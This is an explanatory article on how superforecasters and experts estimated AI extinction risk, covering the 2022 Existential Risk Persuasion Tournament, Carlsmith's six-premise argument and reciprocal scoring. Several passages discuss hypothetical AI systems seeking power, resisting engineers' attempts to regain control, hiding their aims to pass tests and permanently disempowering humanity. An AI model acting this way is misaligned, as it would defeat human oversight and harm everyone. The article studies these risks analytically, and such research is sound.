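# Superforecaster Estimates of AI Extinction Risk: The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and the Six-Premise Reviews

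## Superforecasters, degrees of catastrophe and the six-premise argument

Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate probability forecasts about world events. Since 2022, researchers have asked groups of them how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to wipe out humanity, or to leave it alive but permanently without control of its future, and their estimates have been low. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, the superforecasters' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% for the AI specialists. In a separate project, the company Good Judgment asked superforecasters to review the argument in the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which divides the danger into six steps. They put the probability of all six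 steps occurring by 2070 at about 1%, compared with Carlsmith's initial estimate of 5%.

Two forecasters can give the same low total while expecting very different futures. One may doubt that AI able to overpower humanity will exist this century. The other may think such AI is quite likely but expect companies to hold back dangerous products or governments to shut them down in time.

### Superforecasters and their record

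The term "superforecaster" comes from the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led at the University of Pennsylvania. Between 2011 and 2015 the project competed in a forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency. Thousands of volunteers estimated the probability of events such as a head of government leaving office, or two states signing a treaty, by a stated date. After that date, the organisers graded every forecast with the Brier score. In its simplest form, this is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who said 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. After each year the project named roughly the best 2% of its volunteers superforecasters and put them to work in teams. Good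 Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, now sells their forecasts.

Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, discussed this work in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He said the government-funded tournaments showed that ordinary people could forecast as well as experts in some domains, and perhaps better. But the tournaments did not, in his account, examine the quality of people's explanations for their forecasts.

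Superforecasters' track record therefore rests on precisely worded questions that mostly resolved within a year. Forecasters get no such feedback on extinction by 2100, and scoring would help little with probabilities this small. If humanity survives, a forecast of 0.38% gets a Brier score of about 0.00001 and a forecast of 3% gets 0.0009, so it would take a very long run of similar questions to show which forecaster had better judgment. Their record alone might justify relying on superforecasters for a question about next year's elections, but it isn't enough for AI extinction, where their reasons matter more. This is not evidence that they are wrong about AI.

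### Catastrophe, extinction and existential catastrophe

The tournament's organisers defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of all humans within five years, and extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000.

Carlsmith uses two other outcomes. One is disempowerment, in which nearly all humans permanently and unintentionally lose control of their future to AI systems. This could happen without a single system ruling the world. Many AI systems could compete among themselves without human involvement, much as chimpanzees have no part in human politics even though no one human governs the planet. It would not count as disempowerment if humanity chose to share power with AI.

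Carlsmith follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest case, but an event that kills no one also qualifies if it prevents most of the value that the future could realistically have held.

The tournament's definitions and Carlsmith's can classify the same outcome very differently. Suppose that by 2060 AI systems run the world's industry and armed forces, that nobody can switch them off, and that they keep eight billion people fed, housed and entertained. This would be neither a catastrophe nor extinction under the tournament's definitions, but under Carlsmith's it would be disempowerment and, very probably, an existential catastrophe. A war that killed 15% of the world's population in a year, after which civilisation recovered, would be a catastrophe in the tournament's sense but not extinction,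 disempowerment or an existential catastrophe.

A forecaster can, without contradiction, give extinction from AI a probability of a fraction of a percent and existential catastrophe from AI a probability several times higher. The tournament's 0.38% and Carlsmith's 5% also have different end dates, 2100 and 2070. The 5% covers only catastrophes caused by AI systems that seek power against their designers' intentions. It excludes catastrophes caused by people who use obedient AI for terrible ends.

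### Conditional probability and the six premises

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the supposition that another is true. The usual notation is a vertical bar: P(B | A) is the probability of B given A. If a train has a 30% chance of running late, and a passenger on a late train has a 50% chance of missing a connection, then the chance of both is 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%. The rule extends to longer chains as long as each probability takes all the earlier events for granted:

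P(1 and 2 and … and 6) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × … × P(6 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5)

Estimating the probability of each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones are true is harder than it sounds. A forecaster who thinks powerful AI is unlikely has to include that doubt in the first estimate and then set it aside. By the fifth premise, the forecaster should be imagining a world in which powerful AI exists, is hard to align and has already done enormous damage. A forecaster who gives the fifth premise 5% is making a claim about that world, however unlikely they think it is.

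The AI systems in Carlsmith's argument have three properties, which he abbreviates to APS:

- Advanced capability: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion.
- Agentic planning: they make and carry out plans towards objectives, using a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness: that model is good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people.

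AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, plans in this sense, but it lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the board. A thermostat does not plan at all. The standard is lower than most definitions of human-level AI, because a system has to excel at only some tasks, and a set of simpler programs working together can meet it. Carlsmith set it low on purpose, and warned that some systems that meet it might not be very threatening, even in large numbers.

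Carlsmith calls behaviour misaligned when it is unintended and comes from a system's objectives rather than from incompetence. An employee's clever embezzlement would count, but a bad presentation would not. Most misalignment would not threaten anyone's survival. Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs an electricity grid and, in certain storms, supplies one town when its designers wanted it to supply two. The harm stays limited unless the system also tries to keep or extend its power, for instance by resisting engineers trying to take back control. He worries that systems with faulty objectives will tend to seek power in this way, because money, computing power and freedom from shutdown are useful for almost any objective. Philosophers call this claim the instrumental convergence thesis. A system is "practically PS-aligned" (PS stands for power-seeking) if it never seeks power in misaligned ways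 on any input it meets in use. Full PS-alignment requires the same for every physically possible input.

The argument has the following six premises. All of them concern the period before 2070, and each is conditional on the ones before it.

| Premise | Wording, with the longer ones abridged | 2021 probability |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | "It will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems." | 65% |
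| Incentives | "There will be strong incentives to build APS systems." | 80% |
| Alignment Difficulty | Developers will find it "much harder to develop APS systems that would be practically PS-aligned" than to make misaligned ones "which are at least superficially attractive to deploy anyway". | 40% |
| High-Impact Failures | "Some deployed APS systems will be exposed to inputs where they seek power", with "misaligned and high-impact" results: say, over $1 trillion of damage between them. | 65% |
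| Disempowerment | This power-seeking "will scale (in aggregate)" until it ends in "permanently disempowering ~all of humanity". | 40% |
| Catastrophe | "This will constitute an existential catastrophe." | 95% |

Multiplying down the last column gives the probability that all the premises so far are true. The chance that APS systems become feasible and there are strong incentives to build them is 0.65 × 0.80, or 52%. Including Alignment Difficulty lowers it to 20.8%, and including a trillion dollars of damage lowers it to 13.5%. Multiplying by 0.40 for Disempowerment leaves 5.4%. The last premise lowers this only slightly, to 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to about 5%.

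The report words its second premise slightly differently in two places. The version in the introduction covers incentives "to build and deploy" APS systems, while the version assigned 80% covers only incentives to build them. The decision to deploy therefore has no separate premise among those with numbers, but is part of both Alignment Difficulty and High-Impact Failures.

Carlsmith offered the 5% as a rough and unstable figure. When he put low and then high values into the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking disasters that do not pass through all six steps. Some critics object that long chains of premises push estimates down artificially. The premises are also vague by the standards of a forecasting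 tournament. Open Philanthropy, the grant-making foundation where Carlsmith then worked, told the report's reviewers in *Alignment report reviewer questions* that the claims were imprecise and that it wanted only a loose sense of their views. Superforecasters earned their name on dated, checkable questions, but no judge in 2070 could rule without argument on whether incentives had been "strong" or alignment "much harder".

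By May 2022, thirteen months after publication, Carlsmith had raised his total to more than 10%. The note he added to the report doesn't revise the figures for the individual premises, so it doesn't show which of them he had come to think more likely. In a later essay, Carlsmith writes that, in theory, nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their own probability will later double. This is because a rational forecaster's present probability must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold in future. If more than half of those were at least double today's figure, the average would exceed it. A rational forecaster can still double their estimate within a year, as long as they didn't expect to.

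His latest public statement is from November 2025, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, which explains his move to an AI company. In it, Carlsmith (2025) gave a double-digit probability that the technology such companies are building will destroy humanity's whole future. This estimate has no end date and no breakdown by premise, so it does not update the individual 2021 figures, but it shows that his overall worry had not fallen back to the level of the original report.

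### Technical steps and social steps

Five of the six premises fall roughly into two groups, and Catastrophe fits neither. The technical steps, mainly Timelines and Alignment Difficulty, are claims about what AI can do and how hard it is to align. Incentives, High-Impact Failures and Disempowerment are mainly social steps, which are claims about incentives to build AI, decisions to deploy it, and correction, meaning that people detect misaligned behaviour and contain or reverse it before it becomes permanent.

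Sorted this way, the two kinds of doubt contribute about equally to Carlsmith's 5% estimate. Timelines and Alignment Difficulty multiply to 26%, and the three social steps multiply to about 21%. This split is a baseline for comparing other people's figures, though the sorting is untidy at nearly every step.

The timelines premise is the most straightforward. Carlsmith based his 65% on his own forecast of AI progress and on research at Open Philanthropy, including a model by his colleague Ajeya Cotra that gave more than 65% to "transformative" AI by 2070. He thought anything under 10% was oddly confident. Doubt about this premise explains little of his low total, which would rise only from 5.1% to 7.9% if APS systems were certain to become feasible and nothing else changed.

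In assessing the Incentives premise, Carlsmith took it for granted that people will want to automate powerful tasks. He doubted whether the automation needs systems that plan and understand their strategic situation. Most of the 20% probability he gave to the premise being false rested on the possibility that collections of narrow tools will do the work as well. He also used "incentive" in an unusually wide sense. If people want tables, and flammable wood is the cheapest material for making them, then there are incentives to make flammable tables even though no customer wants a fire. Similarly, there could be an incentive to build APS systems merely because the easiest training methods produce them. A forecaster could therefore reject this premise on purely engineering grounds, although its name suggests economics and politics.

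Alignment Difficulty depends partly on what decision-makers believe and fear, although it looks like the most technical premise. It compares aligned systems with misaligned ones that somebody would be tempted to release. Carlsmith therefore gave it only 40%, even though he thought full alignment would be very hard. If regulation, liability and public anger make a doubtful system unattractive, the premise can be false even if the engineering problem remains unsolved. It can also be false if ordinary testing exposes most misaligned systems before release. A system that hides its aims could pass the tests, but Carlsmith regarded such deception as a fairly specific behaviour, which developers will probably be looking for.

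Practical alignment depends partly on how people use a system. In a March 2022 talk, *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, Carlsmith divides the task in two. Developers have to make the system behave well on some range of inputs, and then they or its operators have to keep its inputs within that range. The wider the safe range, the less operators need to control the inputs. A cautious operator can therefore keep a flawed system practically aligned by restricting where and how it runs.

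One objection to this premise does concern the nature of AI agents. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, contends that the six-premise argument needs a strong version of the instrumental convergence thesis and that none of the leading defences establishes one. If that is right, systems with faulty objectives may often do harm without seeking power, and practical PS-alignment becomes easier to achieve. Carlsmith had already identified this part of the argument as one of the places where his abstractions were most likely to mislead. He noted that training will probably select strongly against any power-seeking that developers can observe. But he argued that a system that understands the uses of power, and has objectives that power would serve, would have to overlook those uses consistently, and he doubted that training could reliably produce this.

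The High-Impact Failures premise requires that somebody deploy the system and that the system then seek power on a large scale. The threshold of a trillion dollars in damage is not extreme. It is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and a sixteenth of one estimate of what Covid-19 cost the United States. Carlsmith gave three reasons to doubt the premise. Smaller failures, which he calls warning shots, would come first and might provoke an adequate response. Companies and governments have strong motives to avoid mistakes this expensive, and the systems may have short time horizons or limited abilities. He still put the premise at 65%, because many actors, some less scrupulous than others, will be able to deploy APS systems, and the reckless ones will put pressure on the rest. He added that warning shots may become rarer as systems get better at predicting which misbehaviour people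 will catch.

The two kinds of claim are hardest to separate in the Disempowerment premise. Whether a bid for power succeeds depends on how capable the AI is and how strong the opposition is, and the opposition will have AI of its own. A skilled hacking system, for example, would face the computer defences of its own day, not those of 2021. Carlsmith gave reasons for expecting correction to work, including the history of nuclear power and human cloning, where societies held back from technologies that looked profitable or useful. As a counterexample, he cited climate change, where emissions kept rising after a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s. His 40% estimate averages over these possibilities. A forecaster who says 5% may believe that governments would act after a trillion dollars of damage, or that the AI systems of 2070 will be too weak, too dependent on human-run factories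 and data centres, or too divided among themselves to win even against a slow response.

Whether human loss of control to AI would be a catastrophe is largely a value judgement. Carlsmith gave this premise a probability of 95% and discussed it only briefly. The main reason to reject it is the expectation that the AI systems in charge would build a good future, perhaps because all sufficiently intelligent minds arrive at similar values. Carlsmith found that idea unpersuasive. Others might hold that people who live comfortably under AI rule have not lost most of what matters. A good record of forecasting elections and treaties is little guide to this question, and a low probability for this premise has no bearing on whether humans would keep control.

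The superforecasters' estimates may be low because they doubt the technical steps, in which case they should give low probabilities to Timelines and Alignment Difficulty. Or they may largely accept those steps but expect incentives, cautious deployment and correction to prevent catastrophe at a later step, in which case they should give low probabilities to High-Impact Failures and Disempowerment. However, someone who thinks AI will simply be too weak to do so much harm would also give those two premises low probabilities. The probabilities can show which premises the forecasters doubt, but readers need the forecasters' written reasons to tell whether the doubt is about how people will act or what AI will be able to do.

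## The 2022 tournament and its AI forecasts

In the summer of 2021, Philip Tetlock and the economist Ezra Karger applied for a grant to run the tournament. Toby Ord had recently published *The Precipice*, which gave his own estimates of the main risks to humanity, and Covid-19 had made pandemics a pressing concern. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger said that he and Tetlock had found no systematic survey of many people's views on such dangers, only personal estimates and some figures jotted down at a conference. Definitions of AI risk ranged from people being annoyed by AI to human extinction, which made the estimates hard to compare. The organisers therefore spent about six months writing precise questions.

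Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy endorsed the project in the call for participants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, and noted that the foundation had not funded it.

### Participants and procedure

The organisers wanted people who had studied existential risk, formally or informally, and could give at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks. They offered forecasting training and pay of $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. They also approached university departments, company research labs and organisations that work on existential risk. Hundreds of people expressed interest. Two analysts classified the applicants using their publications and work history, and a third resolved any disagreements.

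Good Judgment helped recruit the superforecasters. They had either been named superforecasters in a 2015 study or been top performers in the company's later short-run tournaments, according to Williams in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* (XPT is the organisers' abbreviation for the tournament).

The tournament had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Its working paper lists 32 experts in AI, 15 in long-run risks in general, 12 in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk and 9 in climate. Williams also gives 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reverses the two numbers, but her own tables record answers on AI from 88 superforecasters.

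The experts, who included well-published AI researchers, graduate students and think-tank staff, were not a random sample of their professions. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading threat to humanity. In the previous year, 44% of the experts and 11% of the superforecasters had spent more than 200 hours working directly on existential risk. The AI experts' median comes from about 30 people, many of whom already took the danger seriously enough to work on it, so it may not reflect what AI researchers in general think.

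The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up of either superforecasters or experts from all fields, and revised their forecasts. In the third stage, the organisers combined these into teams of both superforecasters and experts, and everyone could revise again. Finally, each team looked at other teams' forecasts and made any last changes. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022.

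All participants had to answer the main questions about catastrophe and extinction. They also answered a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, on topics such as the cost of the largest AI training run, and could answer more if they liked. They explained their forecasts in writing, producing more than five million words in total. Each team combined its members' reasons in a shared document, which was meant to give the best argument for the team's median forecast, plausible arguments for higher and lower forecasts, and the main remaining disagreements.

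The organisers paid bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive rationales and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. Reciprocal scoring, which was based on these predictions, replaced ordinary scoring on questions about dates after 2030.

The questions asked for the overall probability of each outcome, so forecasters had to make their own assumptions about which policies governments would adopt, as Williams points out. The medians therefore combine expectations about regulation and the technology.

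### The AI medians

The table gives each group's median forecast at the end of the tournament. The superforecaster figures come from 88 people. Thirty AI experts answered the catastrophe question and 29 answered the extinction question.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (more than 10% of humans die within five years) | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
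| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction (population below 5,000) | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2030 is one in a million, and the experts' is one in 5,000, or 200 times as high. The experts' median is about 37 times the superforecasters' for extinction by 2050 and about eight times for extinction by 2100. The ratio for catastrophe also falls, from 35 for 2030 to just under 7 for 2050 and 5.6 for 2100.

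The groups disagree partly about when the danger comes. Subtracting each group's 2050 median from its 2100 median puts about 92% of the superforecasters' extinction risk for the period to 2100 after 2050, compared with 63% of the experts'. These shares are rough, because a difference between two medians need not match what any individual forecaster believes. The pattern would fit a belief among superforecasters that AI will progress more slowly, or that AI systems will need decades to gain enough control over the physical world to kill everyone.

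Individual answers varied widely. In the discussion under *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, one of the tournament's analysts reported that the highest first-stage forecast from a superforecaster for extinction from AI by 2030 was 21.9%. The lowest was zero, which would mean certainty that AI will not kill everyone by then, unless the forecaster was rounding. The median is useful here because a few extreme answers hardly move it, but it is a poor guide to what any particular superforecaster thinks.

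Both medians for 2100 lie within the range of earlier estimates. Hadshar lists several, including 1.9% for extinction by 2100 from the forecasting website Metaculus, 5% from a survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, and 0.0005% by 2120 from another author. Ord estimated 10% by 2120, but for existential catastrophe, a broader category that includes extinction.

Some forecasters with good records are far more worried than the tournament's superforecasters. Members of Samotsvety, a small group known for its success in forecasting competitions, estimated a 25% chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100, assuming no catastrophe comes first. People could survive a takeover, so this doesn't directly contradict the superforecasters' 0.38% forecast for extinction. But the estimate is still hard to reconcile with their low figures unless most takeovers would leave nearly everyone alive.

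### AI compared with other risks

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about other dangers in the same terms. It published the nuclear results in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* and the totals in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The pathogen figures, which Williams reports, come from a survey after the tournament. The project's funders worried that open discussion of engineered diseases might give someone dangerous ideas, so participants answered those questions without debating them or writing rationales.

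In the table below, "experts" means specialists in the risk listed, except in the last row, which covers all the experts. The ratio is the experts' median divided by the superforecasters' median.

| Risk by 2100 | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Ratio | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
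| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 2 | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 3.8 | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.85 | 0.0018% | 0.01% | 5.6 |
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 2.2 | 1% | 6% | 6 |

Measured in percentage points, the two groups differ most on AI. The gap is almost 10 points for catastrophe and 2.6 points for extinction, compared with 4 points and about half a point for nuclear weapons. AI also has the largest ratio between the groups' estimates for catastrophe, but not for extinction, where its ratio is barely higher than that for nuclear weapons and far below the hundredfold difference on engineered pathogens. Only seven biorisk experts answered the survey after the tournament, so the hundredfold figure could easily have been different with other respondents.

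The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Their estimate of extinction from AI was low, but it was the highest for any single cause in the table.

The tournament asked about total extinction risk separately, and the superforecasters' answer of 1% is more than double the sum of their medians for the individual causes. Medians need not add up, and the total also includes causes that had no question of their own. The discrepancy is a reason not to read too much into differences of a few tenths of a percentage point.

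Some of the disagreement about AI may come from a more general difference in outlook, since people who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for biological and nuclear risk. In a companion post on humanity's longer-term future, Williams reports that the superforecasters' median year for human extinction was 15,000 and the experts' was 6261.

The experts were less pessimistic than the superforecasters about autocracy. They expected 55% of the world's people to live under it in 2100, while the superforecasters expected 65.5%. Both groups put the chance of extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%. Karger took this agreement as evidence that experts do not simply overestimate every small probability. Forecasters can start from geological and astronomical records when they estimate the risk from asteroids, but they have nothing comparable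 for AI. The agreement therefore suggests that the two groups can handle small probabilities similarly when they have the same evidence about frequency, but it cannot show which group judges better without such evidence.

### How much depends on the extinction threshold

Killing all but 5,000 people is much harder than killing a tenth of humanity. If the superforecasters' extinction figure were low mainly because they doubted that a catastrophe would go that far, they and the experts should roughly agree on the risk of catastrophe, but their forecasts for 2100 differ.

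Almost any route to extinction would first meet the tournament's definition of catastrophe. The probability of extinction is then approximately a product of two others:

P(extinction) = P(catastrophe) × P(extinction | catastrophe)

Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe gives the second factor, the implied probability of extinction after a catastrophe. This is about 18% for the superforecasters (0.38 ÷ 2.13) and 25% for the AI experts (3 ÷ 12). The experts' median for catastrophe was 5.6 times the superforecasters', but their implied probability of extinction after a catastrophe was only about 1.4 times as high. Multiplying these ratios gives the overall difference of 7.9. On a logarithmic scale, the difference in catastrophe forecasts accounts for about 84% of the gap.

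If the superforecasters kept their 18% probability of extinction given a catastrophe but accepted the experts' 12% for catastrophe, their extinction figure would rise from 0.38% to about 2.1%. If they instead kept their 2.13% for catastrophe and accepted the experts' 25% for extinction given a catastrophe, it would rise only to 0.53%. The tournament did not ask for these conditional probabilities directly, so they are estimated from group medians, but the difference between the two results is large enough that it would remain even if the estimates were considerably off.

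The main dispute about AI is whether it will cause a catastrophe by 2100. For nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, the groups differ mostly over whether a catastrophe would go on to kill nearly everyone. The nuclear experts gave only twice the superforecasters' probability of a nuclear catastrophe, but their figures imply 3.7 times the superforecasters' probability that such a catastrophe would end in extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the groups may disagree more about nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, than about the chance of nuclear conflict.

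The extinction threshold matters more for earlier dates. The superforecasters' figures for 2050 imply that about 4% of AI catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with 22% for the experts. On a logarithmic scale, disagreement about catastrophe accounts for only a little over half of the 37-fold gap between the groups on extinction by 2050. Someone might think AI could kill hundreds of millions of people by then but not yet hunt down survivors in remote places. This objection explains much less of the difference between the groups for 2100, although it may still lower both groups' estimates.

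Even the lower threshold, ten percent of humanity, means roughly 800 million deaths, many times the death toll of the Second World War. Hadshar compares the superforecasters' 2.13% with the roughly 14% that Carlsmith's first four premises give for a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. But AI systems could do that much damage through financial fraud or sabotage without killing many people, so a forecaster could accept 14% for such damage and still give 2% for catastrophe as the tournament defines it. The tournament's figures also don't cover a loss of control in which nobody dies.

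### Months of argument and little movement

The Forecasting Research Institute reported when it announced the results that few participants had changed their minds, even among the most active. The organisers had given them time to share their evidence and paid them for persuading others. In principle, a tournament of this kind should bring people's views closer together, because if two reasonable people start from different evidence and then share all of it, each has grounds to move towards the other.

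The journal version, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), also concludes that neither side materially moved the other in four months of discussion. It argues that this would be puzzling if participants weighed evidence as ideal Bayesian reasoners, who revise their probabilities by a fixed rule when they get new information. The lack of movement is less puzzling if people look for support for what they already believe, and do so more freely when no result will embarrass them in their lifetimes.

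As evidence for this, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made unusually extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. The same people also overestimated other participants' long-run AI forecasts. These findings fit the explanation, but a person could sincerely expect little to go wrong in the next few years and much to go wrong later. The superforecasters held their position just as firmly, which also needs explaining. Some participants blamed the format, which relied on slow written exchanges between largely anonymous teammates.

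The groups seem to have moved further apart on one question, the probability of extinction from engineered pathogens. The superforecasters' median fell about tenfold between the surveys before and after the tournament, while the experts' rose slightly. Participants had not discussed this question in their teams. Fewer people also answered the second survey (73 superforecasters, down from 89, and 7 biorisk experts, down from 14), so some of the change may reflect who dropped out.

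Karger said in the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published that the organisers had too few early forecasts on the shorter-run questions to measure any convergence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025 and finds the two groups about equally accurate overall, so the results since then have not given either side an obvious reason to defer to the other.

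### Where participants would put resources

Surveys before and after the tournament also asked participants how they would divide resources among the different risks. One question was about how they would spend an extra $10,000 on avoiding existential risk, and another was about how they would assign 100 new researchers. A third was about how they would divide $50 billion if nobody were yet spending anything to prevent catastrophes.

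Hadshar reports that both groups gave AI the largest share on all three questions, except that in the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters gave nuclear risk the largest share of the $50 billion and put AI second. Hadshar suggests that they may have thought AI deserved less money in total than nuclear risk but was underfunded at the time. In that case, an extra $10,000 or another researcher would do more good in AI.

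This is compatible with a 0.38% probability of extinction. The superforecasters rated AI as the most likely of the named causes of extinction, so someone who cared most about preventing extinction could reasonably put it first. The questions covered only how to divide a fixed budget among catastrophic risks, not whether to take money from hospitals or schools to spend on AI safety. A high share for AI therefore shows how participants ranked the risks, not how large they thought the risk from AI was.

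## How far the tournament's numbers reflect careful judgement

The organisers could not wait until 2050 or 2100 to grade forecasts for those dates, so they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting one another's forecasts. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) explains that ordinary tournaments suit this subject badly because results arrive too slowly and early signs of the long-run outcome are hard to find.

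### Scoring forecasters against one another

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed dividing forecasters with strong records into two separate groups and rewarding each forecaster more the closer their forecast is to the other group's median. Forecasters cannot see the other group's answers but expect them to be well researched, so their best strategy is to research the question well themselves.

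The paper illustrates the danger with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. The prize is the same whether they match on zero or on 500 million. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, and everyone expects that whoever does it will reach the same answer, Bob and Charlie can win only by doing it too. The expectation that careful work leads to the same answer fits the tournament poorly, because after months of work its two groups' median estimates of AI extinction risk differed by a factor of eight.

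A small model in the paper makes the reasoning more exact. Each forecaster receives one imperfect signal of the true answer, θ. They care about being close to θ, with weight α, and about being close to the average forecast, f̄, with weight π, which grows with the prize. Writing E for what a forecaster expects given their signal, the best forecast is

f = (α × E[θ] + π × E[f̄]) / (α + π)

If everyone's signals scatter evenly around the truth, both expectations equal the forecaster's own signal, and honest reporting is the best strategy. But if the whole crowd errs in the same direction, a forecaster who alone recognises the shared error should, by the same formula, correct only a fraction α/(α + π) of it. If the prize matters three times as much to them as the truth, they correct a quarter. Karger and Monrad answer that forecasters with good records are unlikely to share a large bias. That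 is reasonable for elections, but for AI extinction it assumes much of what is in dispute.

The tournament changed the method. As Hadshar describes it, participants gave their own forecast and separately predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. Suppose the medians are 3% for experts and 0.4% for superforecasters. One participant believes 10% but predicts medians of 4% and 0.5%. These predictions miss by 1 and 0.1 percentage points, so the squared errors add up to 1.01. Another participant believes 0.1% and predicts 0.5% and 0.2%, for a total of 6.29. The first participant scores much better, although the second's own belief is closer to both medians.

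Participants gave their own opinions separately from their predictions of other people's opinions. As a result, nobody had to hide an unusual opinion to win a prize, but the reciprocal score rewarded participants for knowing what others thought and gave them only an indirect reason to improve their own opinions.

### Evidence that the method measures accuracy

In June 2021 Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested their original version on ten questions on topics such as Covid-19 cases, the weather and oil prices, which would all resolve within four weeks. They randomly assigned 1,284 people from an online survey panel to three groups. The first group competed for prizes based on the true outcomes, the second competed for prizes based on how close their forecasts were to those of a panel of superforecasters, and the third was entered in a random prize draw.

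The table gives each group's median error, measured in standard deviations from the random-prize group's average. Lower numbers are better.

| Basis for the prizes | Error of the central forecast | Error across the whole range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| True outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters' forecasts | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Random draw | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Reciprocal scoring did as well as ordinary scoring on the main measure, the central forecast (p = 0.40, so chance could easily explain the difference). On the second measure, which also counted the high and low values that participants thought possible, it did worse (p = 0.03), improving on random prizes by about two-thirds as much as ordinary scoring did. The paper's abstract describes the two methods as equally accurate, which is true only of the main measure. The result on the second measure matters for extinction because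 the tournament asked about outcomes at the far end of what people think possible.

This experiment tested what happens when people aim at a good panel's forecasts. Giving more weight to the tournament's best scorers requires separate evidence that people who predict their peers' forecasts well also predict events well. Hadshar cites some evidence of this for short-range questions, and *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, an article on identifying skilled forecasters, reports that scoring people against their peers works almost as well as scoring them against outcomes. One plausible reason is that a single event depends partly on luck, as *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* points out, so comparing someone with a crowd can give a steadier measure of their skill. But this works only where the crowd is roughly right, and nobody has been able to check whether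 crowds forecast human extinction accurately.

### The best scorers' lower estimates

Hadshar reports that participants who scored in the top fifth of their group for reciprocal accuracy gave lower estimates of AI risk by 2100 than their group as a whole.

| Group | Number (catastrophe / extinction) | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters | 88 / 88 | 2.13% | 0.38% |
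| Top-fifth superforecasters | 16 / 16 | 1.82% | 0.088% |
| All AI experts | 30 / 29 | 12% | 3% |
| Top-fifth AI experts | 5 / 5 | 3% | 0.24% |

The top superforecasters' median for extinction is less than a quarter of the median for all superforecasters, but their median for catastrophe is only slightly lower. Dividing their extinction median by their catastrophe median gives about a 5% chance that an AI catastrophe would cause extinction, compared with 18% for all superforecasters. They apparently agreed with their colleagues about the risk of mass death but thought it less likely that almost everyone would die. The five top experts' medians were lower for both outcomes. But the median of five people is one person's answer, so 0.24% is too little evidence for any claim about what the most discerning AI experts believe.

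The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source, not only AI. One explanation is that good judgement helps people both to predict others' forecasts and to estimate risk.

A less flattering explanation is that people tend to guess that others think as they do. The superforecasters' median was low, so a participant with low estimates who assumed that others agreed would predict that median well. Low estimates would then go with high scores whether or not the estimates were accurate. The organisers' own caveat lends some support to this explanation. The superforecasters scored better than the experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while both groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small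 social group and have discussed forecasts with one another a lot.

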